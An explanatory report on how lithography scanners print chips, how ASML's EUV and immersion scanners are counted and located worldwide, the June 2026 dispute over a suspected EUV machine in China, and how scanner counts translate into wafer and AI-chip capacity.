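# What lithography machines and their servicing reveal about chip production

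## How lithography scanners make chips, and who builds and maintains them

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns. A machine called a lithography scanner projects light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon disc, the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. Chipmakers repeat this step for each layer, first the transistors and then the wiring above them, until the wafer holds from a few dozen to thousands of chips. Most of the scanners in chip factories, or fabs, come from ASML, a Dutch company founded in 1984 that also supplies the engineers and spare parts to keep them running.

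### From bare wafer to finished layer

Production usually starts with a wafer 300 mm across. A deposition machine covers it with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, and another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist on top. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes two types of photoresist. Positive resist becomes soluble where light strikes it, while negative resist hardens. Chipmakers mostly use the positive type because it gives finer resolution.

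The wafer then enters the scanner, which measures alignment marks from earlier layers and calculates where to print the new pattern. ASML's current machines have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while printing another.

The scanner prints one rectangular field at a time, shifting the wafer between exposures. ASML explains that the pattern on the mask is four times larger than the pattern on the chip, and the optics shrink it. On one common model, the largest field measures 26 mm by 33 mm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* page, and a 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 such fields. The scanner completes one pass when it has covered the whole wafer.

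Baking fixes the pattern, and developing washes away the soluble resist. An etching machine then removes the film wherever resist no longer covers it. Some layers also need ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how it conducts electricity. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist, and the wafer is ready for its next film.

Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Each patterned layer needs its own mask and at least one pass through a scanner, so a wafer is scanned dozens of times, often on different machines. The whole process can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Chip output therefore lags behind scanner activity. A wafer that receives its first layers in January may not yield chips until the summer.

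### EUV, immersion and dry scanners

The lowest layers of a chip hold the smallest features, and the upper wiring is much coarser, so a fab needs several kinds of scanner. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, or resolution, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25 for a single exposure of regular lines. Once k₁ reaches that minimum, finer printing requires a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture.

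Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use laser light at 193 or 248 nanometres (nm). ASML also counts its i-line machines, which use 365 nm light from a lamp, as DUV. A dry scanner has air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps its numerical aperture below 1. An immersion scanner has a thin layer of water there instead, which allows a numerical aperture of up to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light, which air and glass absorb, so they work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces this light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a US congressional subcommittee.

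The table gives the resolution of current models in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, ASML's *DUV lithography systems* and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*.

| Kind of scanner | Wavelength | Resolution | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, 0.55 NA ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 8 nm | Development of the newest chips |
| EUV, 0.33 NA | 13.5 nm | 13 nm | Most intricate layers of advanced processors and memory |
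| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 38 nm | Critical and mid-critical layers |
| Dry DUV (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 65 nm | Less demanding layers |
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 110 nm | Coarse layers |
| i-line | 365 nm | coarser still | Coarsest layers, chip packaging |

Immersion scanners are close to their physical limit. Their wavelength of 193 nm divided by their numerical aperture of 1.35 is 143 nm, so a resolution of 38 nm implies a k₁ of about 0.27. Even a perfect process would only reach 36 nm. For EUV at an aperture of 0.33, the same ratio is 41 nm, and a k₁ of 0.32 gives a resolution of 13 nm. Fabs with EUV still depend on DUV, which prints most layers in microchips.

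A fab without EUV has to build its densest layers by multi-patterning. In the simplest version, engineers divide the pattern between two masks, each with every other line. The wafer goes through the scanner and the etcher twice, and the second set of lines falls between the first. Another method prints one set of lines, deposits a film on their sides and then removes the lines themselves. This leaves two thin walls for each original line, which doubles the density, and repeating the process doubles it again. This method adds mostly deposition and etching steps, though chipmakers usually need extra scanner passes to trim the walls into a circuit.

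The 7 nm generation takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. These figures presumably cover only the densest layers, since a whole chip needs dozens of passes on any equipment. The extra steps cost money, lengthen production and create more chances for defects. Still, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used DUV alone to make a 7 nm phone processor for Huawei, so lacking an EUV scanner does not rule out advanced production.

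### Nodes, precision and capacity

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, no longer measures any one feature. For example, chipmakers produce the 3 nm node on EUV scanners that cannot print features smaller than 13 nm in a single pass. US export rules treat processors and other logic chips as advanced at 16/14 nm or below. McGuire gives the matching limit for DRAM, a computer's working memory, as a half-pitch of 18 nm. For flash memory, the rules base the limit on the number of stacked layers. "Leading edge" is a narrower term that covers only the newest nodes in volume production.

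Overlay is how accurately a new layer lines up with the layers beneath it. Matched-machine overlay applies when two different scanners print the two layers, and single-machine overlay applies when one scanner prints both. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page lists a matched-machine overlay of 1.3 nm and a single-machine overlay of 0.9 nm for this immersion model. The cheaper NXT:1980Fi has a matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm.

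That difference affects which chips a fab can make. A 7 nm process tolerates a total error of 3.5 nm on the product, of which the scanner may contribute 2.5 nm, while a 5 nm process tolerates only 2.4 nm in total, according to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. On matched-machine figures, the NXT:1980Fi just meets the 7 nm limit but not the 5 nm one. A fab can reduce the error by sending each wafer back to the same stage of the same machine. The older NXT:1980Di achieved 1.2 nm this way, according to ASML's launch announcement in EEJournal. The fab loses flexibility, however, because wafers have to queue for one particular scanner.

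Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of wafer area. A higher dose means exposing each field for longer, which reduces throughput, the number of wafer passes per hour while the scanner is running. An EUV scanner's rated throughput therefore means little unless the dose is also given. ASML rates its NXE:3800E at 220 wafers per hour, at a dose that its *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page gives as 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A fab whose resist needs twice that dose loses some throughput, but less than half, because moving the wafer takes as long as before.

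Rated throughput also overstates what a scanner does in a day. Bits&Chips gives 275 wafers per hour for the NXT:2000i, or 6,600 in 24 hours. The best day ASML lists for the model is 4,600 wafers, about 70% of the rated total. Such gaps partly reflect availability, the share of time a scanner is fit to run, and utilisation, the share of available time it spends exposing wafers. On its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page, ASML claims uptime above 97% for that model. If the NXT:2000i is similar, breakdowns account for little of the shortfall, and most of it comes from waiting for wafers, changing masks and printing layers that take longer than the rating allows for.

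Fabs usually express their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Each wafer makes dozens of passes through scanners, so an analyst can estimate capacity from a count of scanners. ASML expects world capacity for all types of chip to grow by an average of 780,000 wafer starts per month each year between 2025 and 2030.

### ASML, its competitors and the models under export control

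ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV scanners. In DUV it competes mainly with two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. Nikon is the only other long-established maker of immersion scanners, and Canon's optical machines are all dry. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83%. Canon also offers nanoimprint, which presses a template into the resist instead of projecting an image, but no major contract chipmaker has committed to it for high-volume logic production.

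Chinese makers are newer to the market. The leading one, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, made only i-line and some DUV machines in autumn 2025, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The analysis put its share of the world i-line market at about 4%. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with links to Huawei, was reportedly developing machines for 28 nm production. Reports of Chinese-made immersion scanners followed in 2026.

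Export rules for ASML's scanners depend on the model. No EUV scanner has ever gone to a customer in China. Among immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and its successors (currently the NXT:2050i, 2100i and 2150i) need a Dutch export licence. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i have also needed one since 7 September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Before then, ASML had to apply to the US government for those two models. ASML can still export these models if it gets a licence, but the Dutch government can revoke one, as it partly did for shipments of the NXT:2050i and 2100i to China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

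Model names are only a rough guide to what a machine can do. The NXT:1980i family includes the 1980Di, which ASML launched at 275 wafers per hour, and the 1980Fi, which reaches 330. ASML also sells upgrade packages that it says can bring any NXT system to the latest technology. A register that records only the model at delivery will gradually go out of date.

### Why observers look at scanners

A fab holds hundreds of machines besides its scanners, and few companies make those either. By McGuire's figures, five companies, including ASML, hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Scanners are still the better machines to track, because every patterned layer has to pass through one and there are so few of them. ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, including 48 EUV systems and, by Tom's Hardware's count, 131 immersion DUV systems.

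Tom's Hardware puts the price of an NXE:3800E at roughly $180 million, which looks low. The same article gives EUV revenue of €11.6 billion for the year from 48 machines, or about €240 million each, and only four of those were the more expensive High NA model.

EUV scanners are also hard to move unnoticed. Intel's first in Ireland arrived in four Boeing 747s and needed more than 35 trucks for the last part of the trip, according to Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland*. Techzine's *Intel and ASML install first EUV lithography system in Europe* reports that the scanner spans four building levels and has 700 connection points for power, chemicals and gases, and that 100 ASML specialists supervised the installation. Immersion scanners, which Chinese fabs rely on, are smaller and easier to move, so their size is a weaker safeguard.

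The maker stays involved with a machine for decades after delivery. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, some with second or later owners, and the company employs around 10,000 customer support staff. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes first-line engineers working on the machine at a customer's fab while a more specialised colleague reviews its data remotely. While arguing for tighter controls, McGuire said that Chinese fabs probably could not keep their DUV scanners running without ASML's service. Even if he overstates their dependence, a vendor that visits, repairs and supplies a machine has reason to know where it is and something about how it runs.

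Lithography scanners are better evidence of where advanced chips are made than of how many are made. A site with EUV scanners almost certainly makes advanced chips, since the machines make little economic sense for older nodes, although research centres such as Belgium's imec also have them. Immersion scanners are ambiguous because the same model can print layers for both advanced and mature chips. For either type of scanner, output is harder to estimate because it depends on how many machines a fab has, how intensively it runs them, how many passes each wafer needs and how many of the finished chips work.

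## How many scanners there are and where they stand

No public register lists the world's lithography scanners and their addresses. An outsider has to assemble one from ASML's sales figures, trade statistics, chipmakers' announcements and the occasional document that surfaces in a political dispute. The resulting list is fairly reliable for EUV scanners, because the fleet is small and ASML built all of it. It is much rougher for immersion scanners, especially in China, where it is hard to find out which fab has a machine and what the fab does with it.

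### Counting what ASML sells

ASML reports how many systems it sells each year. The totals and EUV figures below come from *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. The immersion figures come from its breakdown by type, and the last category is the total minus EUV and immersion.

| Systems sold | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 | 48 |
| Immersion DUV | 129 | 131 |
| Dry DUV and i-line | 245 | 148 |
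| All lithography systems | 418 | 327 |

The number of lithography systems sold fell by 22% in 2025, but revenue from system sales rose by 12%. The whole decline was in the cheaper dry and i-line machines. The total number of systems sold is therefore a poor guide to advanced capacity, and analysts need the split by type.

ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 EUV scanners with the standard 0.33 aperture and around 130 immersion scanners. It plans to raise both by 30% in 2027, to about 85 and 170 machines, and is looking into another 30% for 2028. Deliveries may differ from capacity, but demand is unlikely to limit them. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

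According to figures that came out in June 2026, 314 EUV scanners were in use and 26 had been decommissioned. They come from a document that ASML circulated in Washington, as reported in TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). That makes 340 scanners in all. The EUV sales in ASML's annual reports for 2018 to 2025 add up to about 300. Early models sold before 2018 and deliveries in the first months of 2026 could plausibly account for the other 40 or so. The two counts are therefore consistent, although both come from ASML.

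ASML prepared the document after a meeting in April. At 65 machines a year, the company would have added another 35 to 45 by the end of December, so about 350 EUV scanners should be in use by then if few are retired.

ASML also divides its system revenue between logic and memory. In 2025 logic brought in €16.1 billion, about two-thirds of the total, and memory brought in €8.4 billion. ASML does not divide its EUV unit counts this way. DRAM makers also use EUV, so counting all 314 scanners as capacity for AI processors would overstate that capacity, perhaps by a lot. The overstatement would probably grow in 2026, since ASML expected memory revenue to rise significantly that year.

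### Placing the EUV fleet

ASML breaks down its sales by region but does not publish a list of customers and their machines. In the third quarter of 2025, China accounted for 42% of sales, Taiwan for 30%, South Korea for 18%, the United States for 6%, and Japan and the rest of Asia for 4%, according to Fudzilla (2025). Fudzilla describes these as shares of units, but ASML bases them on the value of the systems. ASML sold nine EUV scanners and 38 immersion scanners that quarter.

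Regional revenue limits how many EUV scanners each region could have received. Subtracting service revenue from the results in ASML (2025) leaves about €5.55 billion in system sales that quarter. Taiwan's 30% was therefore worth about €1.67 billion, enough for at most seven EUV scanners at the 2025 average price of roughly €240 million. The same calculation gives at most four for South Korea and one for the United States. These maximums add up to more than nine because all three also bought DUV machines.

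The regional shares also give a rough way to divide the existing EUV fleet. China has no EUV scanners, and excluding its 42% leaves Taiwan with 52% of the remainder, South Korea with 31% and the United States with 10%. EUV scanners made up about two-thirds of the value ASML sold outside China that quarter, so the shares partly reflect EUV sales, but they come from a single quarter. An error of ten percentage points in any share would change the estimate for that region by 31 machines. The ranges in the table allow for an error of that size in the two largest entries and for a factor of two in the smaller ones.

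| Location | Estimated EUV scanners, spring 2026 | Plausible range | Main holders and sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 160 | 130–195 | Mostly TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker; Micron also makes memory there |
| South Korea | 95 | 65–130 | Samsung and SK Hynix; the division between logic and memory is uncertain |
| United States | 30 | 15–65 | Intel and TSMC; probably too low, because the quarter was a weak one for US sales |
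| Japan, Europe and elsewhere | 20 | 10–45 | Intel in Ireland, imec in Belgium, fabs in Japan; the key gives Europe nothing |
| China | 0 | 0 | ASML's own count; some US officials suspect one machine |

A single quarter can be badly misleading. The regional split for that quarter contains no European sales, although Intel's Irish fab has been receiving EUV scanners for years. Averaging several years of regional sales would reduce this error but not remove it, because the revenue would still mix EUV with everything else.

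Chipmakers' announcements fill some of the gaps. Companies often publicise the first scanner at a new site, as Intel did in Ireland, but seldom mention later ones. Their announcements are therefore good evidence that a site has EUV but weak evidence of how many machines it has. Press photographs can also show that a site has a machine. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) includes a photograph of a partly assembled EUV machine at imec in March 2026. Because imec is a research centre, an inventory that assigned every EUV scanner to a production fab would miscount this one.

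Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on ASML's accounts. Exporting and importing countries both record the declared value of goods under standard codes, and often the quantity. Dividing value by quantity gives a unit value, and a machine with a unit value above €200 million is almost certainly an EUV scanner. However, the international six-digit code for chipmaking machines covers etchers and deposition equipment as well as scanners. Some countries, including China, use finer codes that separate lithography. Even then, one scanner may cross the border in several consignments, so counting consignments can overstate the number of machines. Customs records are best for establishing that a number of expensive scanners entered a country in a particular month, but analysts need other evidence to identify the fab that received them.

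### What the Select Committee found about China

The best public data on immersion scanners in China come from the bipartisan US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In October 2025 it published an eleven-month investigation of the five largest makers of chip equipment: ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. All five gave it sales data. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue.

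The committee published China's share of ASML's unit sales, which the company does not normally disclose. China's share of immersion scanners was 26% in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML's annual reports list worldwide immersion sales of 81, 125 and 129 machines for those years, so about 21, 56 and 90 went to China.

| ASML immersion scanners | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 81 | 125 | 129 |
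| China's share | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Implied sales to China | 21 | 56 | 90 |
| Implied sales elsewhere | 60 | 69 | 39 |

Seventy per cent of 129 is 90 machines, or 91 if the committee rounded the percentage down. Over the three years, China bought about 167 immersion scanners, almost exactly half of those ASML sold.

The committee's other percentages support these numbers. It put China's share of dry machines in 2024 at 64%, or 157 of the 245 in the sales table. Adding the 90 immersion scanners gives 247. The committee's figure for China's overall share, 59% of 418 systems, also gives 247. This suggests that the committee used the same categories and total as ASML's accounts. The numbers of machines sold to China remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the percentages directly.

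Weak demand elsewhere accounts for part of the jump in China's share. China's implied purchases rose by about 60% between 2023 and 2024, while purchases elsewhere fell from 69 machines to 39. If the rest of the world had bought 69 again, China's 90 machines would have been 57% of the total instead of 70%. Some of the equipment makers told the committee that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, and that they used the spare capacity to fill a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. Part of the surge therefore reflects the timing of deliveries, and 70% should not be taken as China's share in a normal year.

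Tightening export controls also gave Chinese buyers a reason to hurry. Their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the committee, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. So most of the 90 scanners sold in 2024 were presumably from the NXT:1980i family, which can make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning but also suits 28 nm production. The central uncertainty in any estimate of China's advanced chip capacity is how many of these scanners are used to make advanced chips.

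China accounted for 59% of the lithography systems ASML sold in 2024 but only 36% of its revenue, because the rest of the world was buying more expensive EUV systems. An analyst who relied on ASML's published revenue shares would have badly underestimated how many machines went to China.

The committee's data end in early 2025, and estimates for later years are less precise. ASML reported that its DUV business in China was stronger than expected in 2025. If China bought between half and 70% of that year's 131 immersion scanners, it added 65 to 92 more, for a total of about 230 to 260 since the start of 2022. This total excludes machines bought before 2022. In a statement that I-Connect007 reprinted in October 2025, ASML said it expected its sales in China to decline significantly in 2026.

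These totals cover only ASML's sales, so they leave out any immersion scanners from Nikon. They also count sales to any facility in China, whoever owns it. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have fabs there, so some of the 167 machines may be in those fabs and not part of China's own chip industry.

### How the inventory goes wrong

Adding up annual sales counts some scanners twice, because ASML buys back old machines and sells them again. ASML reported selling nine used systems in the second quarter of 2025 and six in the third, and ASML (2026) reported eight in the fourth. With four in the first quarter, used systems made up 27 of the 327 sold that year, or 8%. In the first half of 2026, they made up 17 of 170. Most of these are probably older DUV models, so the double counting hardly affects the EUV total. Resales between chipmakers also change where machines stand, but they don't appear in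 ASML's sales.

Retirements, by contrast, reduce the number of scanners in use. ASML counts 26 decommissioned EUV machines, 8% of all those it has delivered, which an analyst could not have worked out from sales figures. The correction for DUV is small, since nearly all the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

Sale dates can also be misleading, because ASML counts a unit when it recognises the revenue, which may be well after the machine has left the factory. Intel received the first parts of a High NA scanner in December 2023, but ASML recognised its first two High NA sales in 2024. Similar delays can move sales into the next year around any year-end, and this matters more for EUV because ASML sells few of these machines. If five slip from December to January, the annual count changes by a tenth.

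Chipmakers do not always put delivered scanners to use immediately. A chipmaker may receive scanners before its cleanroom is ready, or buy more than it needs because it fears that it will soon be refused a licence. The committee's leaders described China as stockpiling chip equipment, and the rush for the NXT:1980i is consistent with that. Scanners in storage are future capacity but add nothing to current output. An inventory should list them separately, but probably only the buyer and the vendor know which they are.

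For EUV, upgrades cause a larger error than any of these, because they add capacity without changing the number of scanners. ASML carried out a significant number of upgrades on NXE:3800E scanners at customers' fabs in 2025, and it says this work shifted a substantial amount of revenue from systems to service. Its revenue from service and upgrades rose by 26% that year, to €8.2 billion. In October 2026, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the upgrade business had been surprisingly strong in the third quarter, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). If an upgrade raised the throughput of 200 scanners by 10%, the industry would gain as much capacity as 20 new machines would provide, nearly half of what ASML sold in 2025.

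The hardest error to correct occurs when a scanner's real site or purpose differs from what the buyer stated. Until September 2024, the less advanced immersion models needed a licence only for certain advanced Chinese fabs, so a company running older production lines could buy them without one. The committee is concerned that such machines may end up in advanced production, either because the buyer passes them on or because it makes more advanced chips than it declared. It did not allege that any equipment maker had broken the law.

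Corporate ties make the declared buyer of a machine even less informative. SwaySure and PST are among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five equipment makers. They belong to the same Shenzhen state-owned group as PXW, which makes advanced logic chips and which the committee describes as part of Huawei's network of fabs. The United States restricted PXW in December 2022 but the other two only in December 2024, after they had bought large amounts of equipment. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion worth of goods and services to Chinese companies that were already under US restrictions, about a quarter of its Chinese revenue. The rest came from companies that were not on any US list of concern at the time, some of which have since been added. An inventory that sorts machines by the buyer's legal status can therefore change when the lists do, even if the machines stay where they are.

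### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner

In June 2026 a dispute between ASML and the US government tested the EUV count. Bloomberg reported on 19 June that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised the suspicion in a series of meetings with ASML's leaders that an EUV scanner might be operating in China. ASML rejected this, telling Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one.

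*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML considers it close to impossible for anyone to move a scanner unnoticed, let alone run it, because few exist and each weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. ASML titled its document for officials in Washington "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to TechSpot, the company stated in it that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the EUV fleet, and that customers cannot relocate a machine without its help.

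The officials, who spoke anonymously, said they believed ASML was not acting in good faith. According to Tom's Hardware, they alleged it had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including specialised systems for transporting the scanners. They declined to show evidence because of its sensitivity, and they did not say they had proof of a working machine. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions on that point. US officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence.

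Liu reports that many industry observers doubted or even ridiculed the idea, pointing to the cargo planes, installation work and calibration that every EUV scanner requires. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters only that all equipment, components and technology explicitly covered by the controls need a licence. No public evidence has since proved the officials right, and no published finding has cleared ASML.

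ASML's case is strong. The scanners' weight and bulk make secret transport difficult, but their small number is better evidence because it allows a complete check. Every EUV scanner went from one manufacturer to a known customer, so a machine in China would be missing from a customer's site. A chipmaker would notice the loss of a scanner worth around €200 million. Inspectors could also visit all 314 machines, since most of them are in a few dozen buildings at most.

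A scanner that ASML does not maintain will probably not produce chips for long, but engineers could still take it apart in a laboratory. The servicing argument is therefore a good response to Lutnick's reported suspicion, which was about a working machine. It is much weaker against the possibility that a broken or incomplete machine reached China for study.

The 26 decommissioned scanners deserve more attention than they received. ASML can notice when an active machine loses its connection, but it can't track retired machines this way. Confidence that none of them went to China therefore depends on records of who took them away and what happened to the parts. ASML says none is there, and nothing public contradicts it. Still, a sceptical government would do better to ask for the disposal records of those 26 machines than for more assurances about the 314 active ones.

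A count of complete scanners also cannot resolve the allegation about transport equipment and components, because someone could export parts while every complete machine stayed in place. An EUV scanner has about 100,000 components, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML ships spares constantly. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to build a scanner from spare or scrap parts, but the parts could still be exported. Checking that would require export records for parts, which are far more numerous and far less distinctive than complete scanners.

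### Whether immersion scanners are as easy to trace

Most of ASML's reasons are much weaker for immersion DUV scanners. ASML sold 335 of these from 2022 to 2024 alone, about as many as all the EUV scanners it has ever delivered. Chinese fabs legally bought half of the 335, so finding one in China doesn't show that it was obtained illegally. Anyone verifying its use has to establish whether it is in the fab that bought it and prints the kind of chip the buyer declared.

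Moving one is also simpler, since a transfer between two fabs in the same Chinese city involves no border, cargo plane or customs declaration. The machine would still need careful handling and recalibration at the new site. ASML would know about the move if its own engineers did that work, but if the fab's staff or another contractor did it, ASML might find out only later, when someone ordered a part or asked for help. ASML's assurance in Washington about automatic detection covered only the EUV fleet.

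Servicing gives ASML information about many immersion scanners in China. One of the seven repair centres it highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in the country, and press reports place it in Beijing. But this information depends on a working relationship with the customer, and fabs have more ways to keep older DUV machines running without ASML than they do for EUV machines. The contents of the service records therefore matter more for immersion scanners than for EUV, where the count alone is enough to answer most questions about location.

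To close this gap, the Select Committee recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, require location-tracking technology in "appropriate" chip equipment. Manufacturers would continually verify where their machines are, but would report the locations to BIS only when someone suspected a violation. The manufacturers would therefore hold the full location data, and the government would see only part of it.

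Tracking would help most with resale and transfers between sites. It would also settle some disputes quickly, since a manufacturer could show where a particular scanner had been on a given date. The committee did not specify a technology in its proposal, and a tracker that relies on a network connection fails when the fab disconnects the machine. A lost signal would be grounds for an inspection but would not prove that anyone had moved the scanner. The roughly 167 immersion scanners that China bought between 2022 and 2024 would need retrofitting, which requires access to the fab and presumably the owner's consent.

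A larger weakness of trackers is that a fab can change what it uses an immersion scanner for without moving it. A fab that bought an NXT:1980i for 28 nm chips can use it on a 7 nm process in the same building, and the tracker would still show the correct address. The committee evidently saw this, because it also recommended that manufacturers sell only to final users and routinely inspect the fabs to verify what the equipment is making. Those inspections would address the most important uncertainty about immersion scanners, which is how fabs use them, but they would be more intrusive than a tracker, and Chinese customers would have good commercial reasons to resist them.

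## Converting EUV scanners into wafers and AI chips

An analyst who knows how many EUV scanners a chipmaker has can estimate how many wafers it could make in a year. The estimate multiplies the scanners' speed by the hours they spend working, then divides by the number of times each wafer passes through one:

wafers per year = scanners × throughput × 8,760 hours × availability × utilisation ÷ EUV passes per wafer

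For example, suppose a fab has ten EUV scanners that each expose 160 wafers per hour. They are available 90% of the time and in use for 80% of that time, so together they make about 10.1 million passes a year. If each wafer needs 20 EUV passes, the fab can finish about 505,000 wafers a year, or 42,000 a month.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of scanners is the best-known input, at least for the world as a whole. ASML also publishes a throughput rating for each model, but the rating assumes favourable conditions. According to Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, the rating of the NXE:3800E assumes a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), 96 full fields per wafer and a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma. A fab chooses its own dose for each layer and rarely publishes it, so outsiders don't know how fast its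 scanners actually run.

SemiWiki put availability at a little under 90% for the EUV fleet and about 93% for the NXE:3600D, compared with about 95% for DUV scanners. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that high-NA machines were at 84% in July and that ASML wants them to reach 90% in the last quarter of 2026. These figures also depend on how availability is defined. In 2019, EUV uptime averaged about 75%, but customers who put off upgrades got about 85%, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*.

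Chipmakers don't publish their scanners' utilisation. The nearest substitute is the long-term average for whole fabs, which *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts at around 80%. This average covers fabs of every kind, so it may be far off for an EUV fab in a boom year.

Chipmakers keep the number of EUV passes per wafer secret. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand estimates of the number of EUV layers in TSMC's nodes: 10 to 14 for 5 nm, about 25 for the first version of 3 nm, 19 for a cheaper later version, and 20 to 22 for 2 nm. These counts are a minimum for the number of passes, because a layer can take more than one. Chen, in *High-NA Hard Sell*, explains that printing a very dense layer in one exposure could require a dose above 100 mJ/cm², so a fab may prefer multi-patterning.

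### Patel's estimate for one gigawatt of AI chips

Data-centre companies measure their capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated how many EUV scanners it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of capacity. He used Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI processors, as his example.

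By his figures, a gigawatt of Rubin capacity requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for DRAM. He gives 20 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer and roughly 2 million passes in total, but no figures for the other wafers. For those, the table uses 12 passes per 5 nm wafer, the middle of the range above, and assigns the remaining passes to DRAM.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
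|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 12 | 0.07 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.83 million |
| All | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

Memory therefore accounts for about 40% of the passes. An estimate that counted only the processors would miss much of AI's demand for EUV scanners.

Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,300 passes a year. Dividing 2 million passes by that number gives 3.4 scanners, which he rounds up to 3.5. He has no separate term for utilisation, so he either assumes that scanners never wait for wafers or allows for the waiting in his figure of 75.

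These 3.5 scanners can produce chips for another gigawatt every year they operate. Patel estimates that they cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. Chipmakers would therefore buy more scanners at current prices if ASML and its suppliers could build them faster.

### The extension to 200 gigawatts a year

Patel also used the ratio to forecast how many gigawatts of AI chips the industry could make in 2030. He started with 250 to 300 existing EUV scanners and added 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, with annual output rising to about 100 by 2030. That gives about 700 scanners by the end of the decade. Dividing by 3.5 scanners per gigawatt gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

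Patel acknowledged that the 200-gigawatt figure assumes all the scanners make AI chips, "which it's not". It is far too high as a forecast of AI chip production, because EUV scanners also make chips for phones, computers and other electronics. He was testing whether OpenAI's Sam Altman could plausibly get a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year. That would take about a quarter of the total, which Patel considered reasonable.

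ASML now plans two annual increases of roughly 30% in EUV scanner output. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, says these need no new cleanrooms. Output would reach about 110 scanners in 2028, matching Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. If output then stayed at 110, the fleet would grow from about 350 scanners at the end of 2026 to about 765 at the end of 2030, before retirements. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the ceiling would be about 220 gigawatts a year.

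For simplicity, Patel left out improvements in the machines. Tom's Hardware lists a successor to the NXE:3800E, the 3800F, at 260 or more wafers per hour from about 2027, and a model at 300 or more from about 2030. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which would let scanners deliver a given dose faster. If such improvements raised the fleet's average speed by a quarter, Patel's 700 scanners could support 250 gigawatts a year.

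Newer chips may also need more or fewer wafers per gigawatt than Rubin does. Since gigawatts measure electricity, a forecast in gigawatts understates the growth in computing power whenever chips become more efficient.

### Rated speed and measured output

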